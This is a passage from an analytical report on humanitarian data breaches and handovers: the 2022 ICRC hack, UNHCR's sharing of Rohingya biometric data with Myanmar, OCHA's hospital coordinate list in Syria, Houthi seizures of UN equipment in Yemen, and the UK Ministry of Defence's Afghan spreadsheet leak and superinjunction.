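Uren thought Sheriff could well be bluffing, and confirmed with the ICRC on 22 February that it still had no ransom demand and no conclusive evidence of a sale. Anyone who had read that day's press release could have written the post. Two weeks earlier, Sheriff had been trying to buy licences for a well-known commercial hacking tool, which fits poorly with the private tools the ICRC described.

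Other clues pointed to China. The Record (2022) noted that the security company Palo Alto Networks had linked attacks through the same flaw to APT27, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Uren suggested that the Chinese government might have wanted the tracing files to help find Uyghurs living abroad, whom it was trying to bring back to China. He added that many other countries also had a motive and the opportunity. The shared flaw is weak evidence because the code to exploit it had been public for weeks.

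Computer Weekly blamed a nation state in its headline, going further than the ICRC did. In Worley's (2022) interview, *ICRC says cyberattack was 'state-like' in nature*, Massimo Marelli, then the ICRC's head of data protection, said only that the attack was sophisticated enough to be consistent with a state or something like one. He also suggested that the ICRC would not name the attacker even if it found out, because governments could exploit the finding and make it harder for the organisation to work neutrally. The lack of a public attribution is therefore weak evidence that the ICRC does not know who was responsible.

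Nothing published since then appears to name the attacker or show the data in circulation. That is some comfort if the thieves were criminals, who would probably have tried to sell the files or extort money. It is much less comforting if they worked for a government, because an intelligence service that wanted to find exiles or put pressure on their families would have no reason to publish anything, and the people it found might never learn how. The uncertainty differs from that in Afghanistan, where everyone knew who had taken over but not whether they could read the records. Here the intruders could certainly read them, but nobody can say whether they wished the people in them any harm.

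### Repair and notification

The breach did damage even if nobody ever used the data. The ICRC took the servers offline as soon as it confirmed the intrusion, which left the tracing service without the systems it ran on. At the time, the network was reuniting an average of 12 people a day with their families. Mardini wrote a month later that the search for missing people continued at "minimal service levels", with simple spreadsheets in place of the database. The ICRC had relaunched all the systems by 24 June, after outside specialists had tested them by trying to break in. According to *Cyber security incident* (2022), the ICRC's advice to those affected, the tools were still not working at full capacity.

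That advice warned people about messages that claimed to come from the Red Cross and asked for personal information. The risk is serious because someone holding a tracing file could write to a mother, name her missing son and ask where she lives now, and few people would ignore such a message.

Marelli told Worley that there is only so much an organisation can put into security, and that only a common acceptance that such attacks are "just not to be done" could prevent them. In June 2022, the national societies, their federation and the ICRC adopted a resolution on the subject, the Council of Delegates' *La protection des données humanitaires* (2022), in which they said they were shocked by the breach. A norm against such attacks may restrain a government that cares about its reputation and expects to be caught. It would probably not have stopped these intruders, who chose the Red Cross's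 servers deliberately and whom nobody has publicly identified. Installing the patch would have fixed the vulnerability they used, though a group this determined might have looked for another.

Telling half a million people about the breach was slow, since some had moved on and many were migrants. The ICRC and the national societies assessed the risk case by case, then notified people through phone calls, letters, hotlines and public announcements, and sent teams to some remote communities to tell people in person. In *ICRC Security Breach*, the Canadian Red Cross warned people in Canada who had used the service to look for relatives that the breach might affect them.

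Contact can itself be dangerous, for example if a letter from the Red Cross reveals to a hostile neighbour or official that a family is looking for someone. The tracing network's 2024 code allows the data holder to stay silent when approaching a person could endanger them. It also contains a more doubtful exception for data the holder had protected with appropriate security measures. Read literally, this could excuse silence about encrypted files that intruders could still read, as in 2022.

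The intruders could see data about many people, including missing people whom the ICRC had no way to warn. The ICRC could often reach the relatives who had asked for the search, and it offered to let people withdraw their data. Most of the people it told wanted it to keep searching.

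## Records handed to, or demanded by, the authorities people feared

Intruders took the ICRC's tracing records, but the organisations that held records about Rohingya refugees passed them to the government the refugees had fled. Myanmar's laws effectively deny citizenship to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in the west of the country. After Rohingya insurgents attacked guard posts in August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering the refugees in June 2018. By early 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data.

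### One registration, two purposes

Before the joint registration began, Bangladesh had agreed to send refugees' names to Myanmar. In November 2017, the two countries signed a repatriation agreement that required Bangladesh to vet refugees before Myanmar decided who could return. A further agreement between them allowed Bangladesh to use data from UN agencies, and the attached form asked for extensive identifying details. Bangladesh had already registered the refugees once, but according to a later evaluation of UNHCR's work, that registration lacked the detail about home villages and families that the lists would need. UNHCR signed its own data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018.

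Staff recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Everyone over 12 received a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services. UNHCR persuaded the government to put in writing that nobody should force a cardholder to return. UNHCR also gave the government much of the data. It told Human Rights Watch that it did not help draw up the lists for Myanmar. But it said that from 2019 the names and biometrics on them came from its data, in analogue form such as non-digital thumbprint images.

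UNHCR had a serious reason for helping. Myanmar's authorities call the Rohingya Bengalis, implying that they belong in Bangladesh, and most refugees have no papers to prove otherwise. A family that cannot show it lived in Rakhine may never be allowed back, even if the country becomes safe. UNHCR's *News comment* (2021) explained that the agency had used the registration to establish refugees' former residence and their right to return, which does not expire. By this argument, withholding the names from Myanmar would also have harmed the refugees, because the government that expelled them could then deny that they had ever lived there.

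### What the refugees agreed to

Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration and spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had observed it or taken part. All but one of the refugees said that staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Three learned of the possibility only after they had given their details. Another later noticed on his printed receipt that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar. He said nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

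The one man who remembered the question had agreed to it. "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card," he explained.

UNHCR denied breaking its rules. It said in a public statement that staff had asked separately and expressly about sharing data with Myanmar, counselled families in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It also said that families who refused still got the card and the same aid. An official told the researchers that each refugee had signed a form with a tick box, but the refugees said they had signed nothing and had only answered questions while a field officer typed. UNHCR conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

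The accounts of 24 people cannot show what happened in hundreds of thousands of interviews. Of the 24, 21 had discovered that Myanmar had cleared them for return, which gave them a particular reason to look back on the registration with suspicion. But UNHCR, which said that the "vast majority" had consented, did not say how many had refused, and that number would be the best test of its account. UNHCR counted some 880,000 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh in 2021, so Bangladesh's lists covered about 94% of them. Either almost everyone agreed, or refusing did not reliably keep people off the lists. It would be surprising if almost everyone agreed, since refugees had protested in the camps in November 2018 partly because they feared that the data would help to send them back.

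UNHCR's public remarks at the time could easily have misled people. In September 2018, one of its registration officers told a Rohingya radio programme that the card had nothing to do with repatriation. The officer said Bangladesh would share limited information with Myanmar about who people were and which village they came from, but did not mention photographs or thumbprints. Two months later, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". The agency later complained that Reuters had quoted the official selectively.

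UNHCR's repatriation handbook tells staff never to link registration for aid directly with registration for return, because refugees may think they need one to get the other. UNHCR replied that this rule covers people signing up to go home, not checks on whether Myanmar would accept them. These are different, and Myanmar's approval does not oblige anyone to leave. But the reason for the rule applies to both, because refugees questioned by the officer who controls their ration cards may think they must agree in order to get aid.

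Before such an arrangement begins, UNHCR policy also requires a data protection impact assessment, a study of how a transfer might hurt people. The agency said it had done several risk assessments but not a "full-fledged" impact assessment. Human Rights Watch objected that the risk assessments did not seem to consider the forced returns from Bangladesh to Myanmar in the 1970s and 1990s.

### What Myanmar has done with the names

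Myanmar took years to work through the lists. It had accepted about 42,000 people as eligible to return by early 2021 and 180,000 by April 2025, when officials still had to check the photographs and names of another 70,000 more closely, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar confirms 180,000 Rohingyas eligible for repatriation*. The pace has since picked up, and by the end of July 2026 Myanmar had checked 426,545 of 828,824 names and recognised 308,797 people as former residents of Rakhine, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026).

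These figures give UNHCR's argument some support. A government that treats the Rohingya as foreigners has now stated publicly that more than 300,000 of them once lived in its territory, though it has not recognised them as citizens. Many Rohingya fear that returning would mean accepting Myanmar's National Verification Card, which they think undermines their claim to citizenship.

The same checks could harm the other people on the list. Myanmar said it could not verify 113,507 people, more than a quarter of those it had checked, and it can now cite that review to keep them out. It accused a further 4,241 of terrorist activities. Years earlier, one refugee told Human Rights Watch that his name was on a Myanmar government list of suspected insurgents and that he had then been cleared to return, which he feared was a trap. Relatives of the accused who still live in Myanmar may also be in danger,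 although the published figures do not show whether the authorities have acted against anyone.

Nobody has gone back through this process. The governments planned returns for January and November 2018 and August 2019, but no refugees came, the Dhaka Tribune reported. In 2021, UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm to refugees or their families from data sharing. But all 21 refugees who learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return left their shelters and hid in other camps. One said his family fled because Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze their hut. In November 2018, an aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to round people up and put them on buses. The lists caused fear and upheaval even though Bangladesh forced nobody over the border.

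In February 2021, after the refugees had registered, the army that had driven them out overthrew Myanmar's elected government and inherited the lists. The man who had agreed to share his data said he had assumed UNHCR would pass it on only once people could return safely. The Arakan Army, a rebel force, has since captured much of Rakhine, so Myanmar's government is deciding who lived in places it no longer controls. According to BNI's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation*, Bangladesh's foreign minister told parliament in 2026 that the conflict made safe returns impossible for now.

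### Hospital coordinates in Syria

In 2014, the UN's emergency coordination office, OCHA, set up a "humanitarian deconfliction" arrangement in Syria, under which it gave military powers the locations of hospitals in the hope of preventing attacks on them. Aid groups could choose to send in their coordinates, and those that did accepted on the form that OCHA would share them. OCHA passed the coordinates, without checking them, to the US-led coalition, Russia and Turkey. It did not send them to the Syrian government, which was bombing rebel areas with Russian help, because it expected Russia to pass them on.

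The groups that joined did not trust the recipients. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, reported in June 2019 that 12 organisations with 60 clinics in the rebel-held north-west had signed up the year before. They expected the attacks to continue but hoped a public record of who knew the clinics' locations would deter some. Sharing coordinates also makes it harder for an air force to claim it hit a hospital by mistake.

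Accounts differ on how free the choice was. The Syrian American Medical Society, one of the groups, said in 2018 that its doctors fully endorsed the decision. After the bombing got worse, the head of the health authority in Idlib, the last province the opposition held, told the New York Times that many donors would not support clinics outside the system. "Therefore, we did not have much of an option," he said. Asharq Al-Awsat published the investigation as *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*. Doctors who depended on those donors were in a similar position to refugees who depended on a card.

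The Times compiled a list of 182 protected sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them, all hospitals or clinics, between April and late 2019. Mark Lowcock, the head of OCHA, had already asked the Security Council why a hospital would want to give him its location "if that information is simply being used to target the hospital". In June 2019, he wrote to Russia to ask how it used the details, according to The New Arab's *Russia faces grilling by UN over bombed Syria hospitals*.

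### Did the list guide the bombs?

The UN Secretary-General appointed a three-member Board of Inquiry to examine seven attacks in 2019. The Board could not visit the sites because the Syrian government did not answer its requests, UN News (2020) reported. It relied on witnesses, aid groups, UN agencies and satellite images, and made no legal findings. It excluded one hospital that was neither on the list nor supported by the UN.

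The Board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies carried out the strikes on a surgical hospital and a child protection centre, and that the government struck a health centre in the village of Rakaya. It also attributed an attack on a school to the government or its allies, according to The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020). It called the government's responsibility for damage to a second health centre only "plausible". The sixth attack killed 11 people in a Palestinian refugee camp near Aleppo, and the Board thought it probable that rebels or the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham were responsible. The Board reached no conclusive finding about the attacker in any of the four attacks whose findings appear in full in Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*. Some summaries omit these differences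 in certainty. Security Council Report's *May 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), for example, described all six attributions as "highly probable".

For both health centres and the child protection centre, OCHA had emailed accurate coordinates to Russia and to none of the other intended recipients. That fits the suspicion that Russia passed the list to Syrian pilots as a set of targets. But the Board could not tell whether the Syrian government had received the information, and without that link the list does not explain why the bombs fell where they did. Bombs had also landed about 100 metres from the Rakaya centre two days before the strike that closed it, and about 50 metres from the child protection centre the day before. These could have been earlier attempts to hit the same buildings or general bombing of the area.

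Mistakes in the list are a better test of whether attackers used it. The Times found that the coordinates on file for one hospital bombed in May 2019 pointed to an unrelated building about 765 metres away. A pilot relying on the list would have missed the hospital, so the attackers probably found it some other way. The coordinates for a health centre near the site of a November airstrike were off by about 240 metres. Hospitals were also frequent targets before they joined the list. Of roughly 120 attacks on Syrian health facilities in 2018, only a handful reportedly hit listed sites. Idlib's health chief nevertheless believed that bombing had become more precise after clinics shared their locations. He may be right about some strikes, but the government's offensive in 2019 would have brought more bombing anyway.

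Russia responded that the list itself was unreliable. Its ambassador to the UN said that one supposed hospital stored firearms and that Russia had received 12 false coordinates in July 2019 alone. The Times showed that some of his claims were false, but also found that at least three relief groups had submitted wrong locations. One group, which had left the task to a pharmacist, gave wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites, and the errors stayed on OCHA's list for eight months. Russia left the arrangement in June 2020, two months after the Board's findings became public, accusing opposition groups and terrorists of abusing it, according to RNZ (2020).

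The Board recommended that OCHA share the information more widely by notifying every party directly, including the Syrian government, unless an aid group objected on security grounds. Syria could not then have claimed ignorance. Notification seems to work better where the recipient has reasons to avoid hitting aid workers. In Yemen, OCHA had given a Saudi-led coalition 64,000 locations by late 2018, compared with 778 in Syria, and Lowcock judged the system there "largely effective" at preventing accidents.

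### Servers and staff in Yemen

In August 2024, the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sana'a, sent a delegation to the UN human rights office there and made local staff hand over documents, vehicles and keys, according to UNOG Newsroom's *OHCHR*. A UN spokesperson replied that taking documents by force violated the UN's legal immunity.

On 31 August 2025, Houthi forces raided several UN offices and detained at least 19 staff, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Houthi Arrests of UN Staff* (2025). Three days earlier, an Israeli attack had killed the Houthis' prime minister. CIHRS, an Arab human rights organisation, reported that the men who stormed the WFP and UNICEF buildings demanded a list of specific staff names, took laptops and servers, and searched the personal phones of the people there. An informed source told Human Rights Watch that the Houthis had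 held and interrogated many staff inside the offices for several days.

In October 2025, the Houthis entered another UN compound in Sana'a and held 20 staff there. An anonymous UN official said the Houthis had confiscated every phone, server and computer, according to Gulf Today's *Houthis detain 20 staff, including 15 foreigners* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Houthi rebels raid UN building in Yemen* (2025) reported that the Houthis' leader claimed to have broken up a spy cell linked to humanitarian organisations. By early 2026, they were holding nearly 70 UN staff on alleged espionage charges, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Official* (2026). Authorities who regard aid work as spying can use even an ordinary staff directory to identify suspects.

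The seizures have continued. On 29 January 2026, the Houthis removed most of the telecommunications equipment from at least six empty UN offices in Sana'a without giving a reason. UN Yemen (2026) protested that the UN had imported all of it with the required permissions. In September 2026, the Houthis took over the UN compound in Mokha, on the Red Sea coast. The eight local staff had already left the area, according to Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026).

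These accounts describe equipment but not the files on it, so they do not establish whether the Houthis also obtained the names of aid recipients. The direct evidence of harm concerns staff, and it does not show that seized records led to any particular arrest.

### Why nobody can call a copy back

Once Bangladesh had the refugees' data, UNHCR could delete only its own copy. Suppose a woman who agreed to share her details in 2018 changed her mind after the 2021 coup. UNHCR could amend its file the same day, but it would then have to persuade Bangladesh to withdraw her name from a list already sent to Myanmar, and Bangladesh would have to persuade Myanmar to remove it. Myanmar has no reason to agree, and its officials would learn from the request that she was afraid of them.

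A contract helps only if the first holder of the data can enforce it. UNHCR said its agreement with Bangladesh limited how the government could use the data and required UNHCR's written authorisation before disclosure. Outsiders cannot check these terms, because UNHCR says it may not release the agreement without Bangladesh's permission. UNHCR also needs the government's cooperation to work in the camps. If Bangladesh broke the agreement, UNHCR's strongest response would be to stop cooperating, which would hurt the refugees first.

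UNHCR wanted the register to give people identity papers and the option of going home one day, while Bangladesh wanted them to go home. Sending the names served both aims for a while, which may be why the arrangement looked acceptable in 2018. The refugees had accepted a card from UNHCR and Bangladesh, and most of those interviewed had not known that their data would then go to a third party. In Syria, the clinics at least had a form that named the recipients, but it did not name the government whose aircraft they feared most.

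Once a record has been handed over, correcting an error is as hard as withdrawing the record. Bangladesh cannot make Myanmar reconsider its view of the 4,241 people it calls terrorists. A user similarly loses control of their conversations when a court orders an AI company to hand them over, since deleting them afterwards does not affect the court's copy.

The organization that first holds the data therefore has most of its control over it before sharing it. Since September 2019, OCHA has let aid groups in Syria choose which parties receive their coordinates. A clinic in Idlib could leave out Russia, but it would then not be notifying the air forces most likely to bomb it.

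## The British spreadsheet of Afghan applicants

On 22 February 2022, an official at the British Ministry of Defence emailed an Excel file to a trusted contact outside the government. The file appeared to cover about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because they had worked with British forces, but it also contained hidden data on more than 18,500 applications. The official did not know the hidden data was there, and the ministry took 18 months to notice the leak. Bangladesh, by contrast, had sent the Rohingya lists to Myanmar deliberately.

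The file had 33,345 lines of data on 18,700 applicants, according to *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The lines gave names and contact details, and sometimes information about relatives. The defence secretary, John Healey, told the Commons in July 2025 that in a few cases they also named MPs, senior officers and officials who had supported an application (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

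The file also had a column for case notes. When the High Court let the press report the breach that month, it still banned anyone who had held the file from describing the types of information in that column, so outsiders cannot fully judge how much the file revealed.

### Why the ministry sent the file

The people in the file had applied under the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP), which opened in April 2021, or under an older scheme for interpreters. ARAP applicants had to show that they had worked for or with the British in exposed or meaningful roles. After August 2021, Britain had no staff in Afghanistan to ask and no access to Afghan employment records. The ministry wanted the contact's help in checking whether the 150 applicants were genuine, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The ministry did have some evidence of its own. British payment records that caseworkers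 had not consulted later helped former Afghan commandos overturn refusals.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, accepted that there was "inherently some risk" in sharing data with outsiders to confirm people's identities. The ministry's systems were not designed for this, and its staff were hurrying because they believed applicants' lives were in danger. That is a reasonable defence of sending 150 names, but the other records were not part of the check.

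Excel makes this mistake easy. A user can hide rows, columns or whole sheets, or filter a long list to show only a few lines. The hidden data stays in the file, and the recipient can usually reveal it with a few clicks. Copying the 150 visible lines into a new file would have left out the rest.

### Why MPs called the breach foreseeable

In July 2026, MPs called the breach a "foreseeable systemic failure" in the Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026). They traced it partly to Ben Wallace's choice to keep eligibility decisions away from the Home Office, which runs immigration. Wallace, the defence secretary who set up ARAP, thought the Home Office would blur the line between people who had helped British forces and others. He admitted that his ministry therefore had "to design and make immigration databases from scratch", according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed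 by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*.

Officials first managed the applications in spreadsheets on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. A purpose-built casework system arrived in May 2022, three months after the email. Such a system normally lets an official open or export one person's case without handling the others, whereas emailing a master spreadsheet sends the details of everyone in it.

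The ICO had published guidance on hidden data since at least 2015, and from June 2021 central government required officials to check spreadsheets for hidden tabs, columns and rows before sharing them. The ministry had also issued its own guidance, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a detailed summary of the Committee's findings. But the ministry told MPs that the team had high turnover and lacked training, and that managers put too little emphasis on responsibility for data.

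The team had made a similar mistake five months earlier. In September 2021, someone put ARAP applicants' email addresses in the "to" field instead of "bcc", so 245 applicants could see one another's addresses. The ICO fined the ministry £350,000 over this and related incidents, but not until 2023, too late to encourage more care with the spreadsheet. The ministry said it would pay up to £4,000 to each of 277 people affected, but by September 2025 it had paid none of them.

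Wallace told the Committee that the breach could have happened only if somebody had ignored procedure, and that "someone definitely did not do their job". But the ministry said in written evidence that officials had been "following agreed processes". The ministry's account is more worrying because it implies that a careful official could have followed the rules and still sent the file.

The ICO was less critical than the MPs. It thought the ministry did have policies to deal with the risk, and did not fine it for the spreadsheet. But the ICO's view carries less weight than usual because it did not run its own investigation. Much of the material was secret and a court order restricted disclosure, so the ICO oversaw the ministry's internal inquiry instead.

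Lord Beamish, who chairs Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, asked why the ministry had kept such data on a "low-side" system rather than a secure encrypted one, The Independent reported. Encrypting the stored file would not have helped, because the official was entitled to open it. A network that could not send email to outsiders would have stopped this mistake but would also have made it harder to check the 150 applicants.

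The Defence Committee found no sign that the ministry had held any individual responsible. David Williams, the ministry's most senior civil servant at the time, accepted that the department had seriously failed and said this was one reason he decided to step down.

### From a Facebook post to a superinjunction

On 14 August 2023, the ministry learned that someone had anonymously posted details of ten people from the file in a Facebook group. Healey later gave the number as nine. The poster claimed to have 33,000 lines of ARAP data, which is close to the real total, so the poster had probably seen the whole file. Two journalists contacted the ministry, as did a woman who helps Afghans with their applications, whom the Committee calls Person A. She said caseworkers in Pakistan had told her there was "no cause for concern". Within four days, the ministry had asked Facebook to remove the posts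 and notified the police, who decided not to open a criminal investigation.

The ministry then asked the High Court to keep the breach out of the news. On 1 September, a judge went further than the ministry had asked and granted a superinjunction, which prohibited anyone from revealing the breach or the order itself. Chamberlain (2025), who reviewed the order as the judge in charge of the case from October 2023, gives its history in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*.

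The ministry argued that the Taliban might not know the file existed. It said that if news of the file got out, they would look for a copy, probably find one, and perhaps kill or injure thousands of people before Britain could help. Moving families out of Afghanistan takes months, and any public warning would reach the Taliban as soon as it reached the applicants. This was a strong argument for a short delay, and Chamberlain accepted it in November 2023, when the government had no plan for protecting the people in the file. He extended the order again in February 2024 because it might save the lives of just over 4,000 people whom the government had already decided to relocate.

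But Chamberlain doubted that secrecy helped the people whom Britain was not going to relocate. They could not hide, move house or leave the country to escape a danger they had never heard of. The ministry expected the Taliban to get the file within months or years. In May 2024, he decided to end the order, reasoning that these people would be better off learning of the breach from the ministry than from a "knock on the door by the Taliban". By the end of July 2025, the ministry had rejected 13,958 of the 18,700 applicants, about three-quarters.

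The Court of Appeal overruled him on 26 June 2024, holding that he had not properly compared what would happen with and without the order. The judges thought lifting it would turn a real possibility that the Taliban would acquire the data into "a virtual certainty". They also thought he was wrong to hope that public pressure could help the people Britain was leaving behind, because policy would not change in time.

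The disagreement was largely about what the Taliban already had and how quickly they would get the rest, and secrecy made both hard to establish. Chamberlain had warned that the ministry's assessments based uncertain judgements on other uncertain judgements. The order also excluded most of the people who might have corrected them, creating what he called a "scrutiny vacuum". The newspapers involved reported nothing for almost two years, but this could not stop private individuals from passing copies of the file to one another.

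The superinjunction did not prevent ministers from telling Parliament, but they chose not to, arguing that publicity would help the Taliban. In December 2023, a minister briefed Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman, and served him with the superinjunction at the start of the meeting, according to Westminster Brief. Other members of the future cabinet learned of the breach only after they took office in July 2024. The ministry also left the breach out of its 2023–24 annual report. It said it had not told the head of the National Audit Office because of the superinjunction, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025).

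The government eventually asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant, to reassess the risk. His review concluded in June 2025 that the file probably added little to the danger its subjects already faced. Chamberlain found that this fundamentally undermined the case for secrecy and lifted the superinjunction on 15 July 2025.

The Defence Committee agreed that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, but objected that the order had lasted far longer than anyone first intended and that such a reassessment should have come much sooner. It asked future governments to treat the case as an exception, review the reasons for any such secrecy regularly, and bring in outside critics as soon as it was safe. The Court of Appeal had ordered a review at least every three months. Chamberlain carried out these reviews, but had to rely mainly on the ministry's own assessments until Rimmer reported.

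### The Afghanistan Response Route

While the breach was secret, the government set up a secret scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, to bring some of those affected to Britain. It was for people in the file who were at the highest risk from the Taliban because of the breach, were in Afghanistan or another high-risk country, and did not qualify under other schemes. The first invitations went out in April 2024, eight months after the Facebook post and more than two years after the email.

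In December 2023, ministers planned for the scheme to take about 200 applicants, or roughly 1,600 people with their families. By October 2024, the plan had grown to about 3,000 applicants, or 24,000 people with their families. The government closed the scheme on 4 July 2025, after Rimmer's review. By then it had made offers to only 1,531 applicants. It expected 7,355 people, including relatives, to come under those offers, and 3,383 of them had arrived by June 2025. Another 3,185 applicants in the file had resettlement offers because they qualified under ARAP anyway.

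The ministry estimated that the scheme would cost about £850 million, of which the government had already spent about £400 million. The National Audit Office could not get enough evidence to be confident in these figures. The ministry had mixed the scheme's costs with its other spending on Afghan resettlement, and said it did so to comply with the superinjunction. The estimate also leaves out compensation claims, whose cost nobody yet knows.

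The auditors estimate that all Afghan resettlement between 2021 and 2033 may cost £5.7 billion, but this much larger figure includes many people who would have come to Britain without the breach. Moving people in the file to the front of the queue also delayed some eligible Afghans whose details had not leaked.

### What the applicants learned

In August 2023, officials tried to warn applicants and other eligible people in Pakistan that someone might have their contact details. The ministry did not contact others who might be affected, because it feared that word would spread and wanted time to decide what to do. Most people in the file heard nothing until 15 July 2025, when the ministry sent messages in English, Dari and Pashto just before Healey's statement. The government estimates that it reached 96% of those affected.

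Many of those affected learned at the same time that their details had leaked, that the government had known for nearly two years, and that ARAP had closed to new applicants two weeks earlier. The Ministry of Defence's *Letter from DARR to ARP eligible individuals who remain outside the UK* (2025) apologised to people who already had a right to come to Britain and assured them that their eligibility had not changed. They had to use an online checker to find out whether they were in the file.

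The notices were hard to act on because they did not specify which details the file contained, whether it named the recipient's relatives, or what the recipient should do. A man in Kabul whose old address had leaked might be safe if he had already moved, but a man whose brother's name had leaked might need to warn his brother. The ministry also ran a telephone line, but only in English, and its staff could not verify callers' identities or tell them whether they were affected.

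There is a case for some of this vagueness, because a phone in Afghanistan may have changed hands, and a message repeating a person's leaked details could reveal them to whoever had the phone. But the ministry could have given general advice about relocating, warning relatives or changing phone numbers without revealing anyone's record. The Defence Committee wants the government to treat such notices in future as a way of protecting people, with advice that depends on where they are and how much danger they face.

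Refugee Legal Support, a charity, surveyed 231 people who knew their data was in the file. Of these, 38% found the security advice helpful, and 63% thought the ministry had taken too long to tell them. Respondents may not be typical, since people who had trouble with the system were probably more likely to be in touch with the charity. Person A told MPs she received more than 5,000 messages on the day the news came out. Rafi Hottak, a former interpreter for British forces, said people panicked and some sold everything they owned to flee to neighbouring countries.

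The ICRC had announced its breach one day after confirming it. It had less reason to stay silent, because skilled intruders had deliberately targeted its files and would learn nothing new from an announcement. The ministry feared that publicity would alert the Taliban to a file that strangers already had. This fear could justify some delay, but as months passed, it became more likely that the Taliban would get the file before the people in it learned of the leak.

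### Later breaches and the government's reply

Mistakes continued under the new casework system. The Defence Committee counted 18 more data incidents in the same team between February 2022 and November 2023. In August 2025 the ministry disclosed 49 breaches at the unit since 2021, of which it judged seven, including the spreadsheet, serious enough to report to the ICO. These totals are a poor guide to how much harm each incident could have caused.

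That same month, the media reported a breach at a subcontractor that handled flights at London Stansted Airport. It reportedly involved information on 3,700 Afghans who had flown to Britain between January and March 2024. The ministry said the incident had not affected its own systems, but that did not protect passengers whose details it had passed to the subcontractor. The passengers were already safe in Britain, but some probably still had relatives in Afghanistan.

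Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which oversees government spending, had criticised the ministry's use of spreadsheets in November 2025 and asked it for a full list of its improvements, according to Wired-Gov. The government responded to that report in January 2026. After the Defence Committee's report in July 2026, a ministry spokesperson said that the incident "should never have happened" and that stronger data protection standards and casework processes were already in place (Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*).

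The government had two months to reply formally to that report. On 15 October, about two weeks after the deadline, the Committee's chair wrote to the minister for defence readiness about the response, which suggests that the response was late or unsatisfactory. The minister replied on 18 November, according to UK Parliament's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025).

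## How much the data added to the danger

In December 2025 Rafi Hottak, the former interpreter who described the panic of that July, told MPs about an Afghan interpreter who feared for his family and moved his father to Iran (Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The household needed a man at its head, so an uncle moved in. A few days later the Taliban raided the house, and the uncle died. The spreadsheet that the Ministry of Defence leaked in 2022 may have led the Taliban to the house, but a neighbour or an old personnel file could also have done so. The family had felt in danger before it knew of any leak.

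How much the data added depends on whether the Taliban would have found the same people without it. Hottak said he could not prove that the breach had affected any particular case. A Daily Mail journalist who gave evidence beside him knew of people on the list who had suffered reprisals since, but could not say the list was the reason.

### Why a killing is hard to trace to a record

The Taliban do not explain how they find people, and they have many ways to do it. Afghans who had resettled in Britain said the Taliban relied mainly on social media. Person A, the volunteer caseworker who was among the first to report the breach, told MPs that when the Taliban captured an officer, they went through his phone for his contacts (Defence Committee, *Oral evidence* (2025), November).

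Most reports come from people whom the Taliban found. Someone whose name a fighter looked up without finding a match may never learn of the search. The former commander whose iris scan found no match is a rare exception, because he saw the scanner.

The superinjunction made it harder to tell how much the leak added to the danger. Sara de Jong, a professor at the University of York who studies what happens to interpreters, told MPs that people who learn of a crime years later can hardly work out what caused what. An applicant who knew nothing of the leak in 2023 had no reason to write down when a stranger phoned or who came to the house.

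The published counts of killings do not show how much the leak added to the danger either. Paul Rimmer, the retired civil servant whose review ended the secrecy, compiled several of them. Human Rights Watch documented more than 100 killings or disappearances of former security personnel in four provinces in the first 11 weeks of Taliban rule. The UN mission recorded 800 violations against former officials and soldiers by June 2023, including killings, arrests and torture. Rawadari, an Afghan human rights organisation, documented 83 killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2023 and 91 in 2024. Part of the leaked file had appeared on Facebook in August 2023, but the rise is weak evidence that the leak led to more killings, because totals this small can easily differ by eight from year to year by chance and the Taliban have made such killings very hard to document.

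A better test would compare people in the file with people who did the same jobs but applied after 22 February 2022, the day the official sent the file. If the Taliban were using it, the first group should have suffered more. The ministry has both sets of names, but it would have to find out what happened to thousands of people in hiding. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### What Rimmer concluded

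Rimmer, deputy chief of Defence Intelligence until 2020, did most of his interviews in February and March 2025, speaking to UN staff, academics, activists, resettled Afghans and officials from allied countries. He also looked through the leaked file, though not line by line. He acknowledged in *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025) that much of his evidence was anecdotal.

Nearly four years after the takeover, he found little evidence of a Taliban campaign of retribution against people for their past jobs. Killings continued, but he thought many arose from local feuds or from suspicion that the victim was resisting the Taliban now. He judged that posing a current threat put a person in more danger than having worked for the other side.

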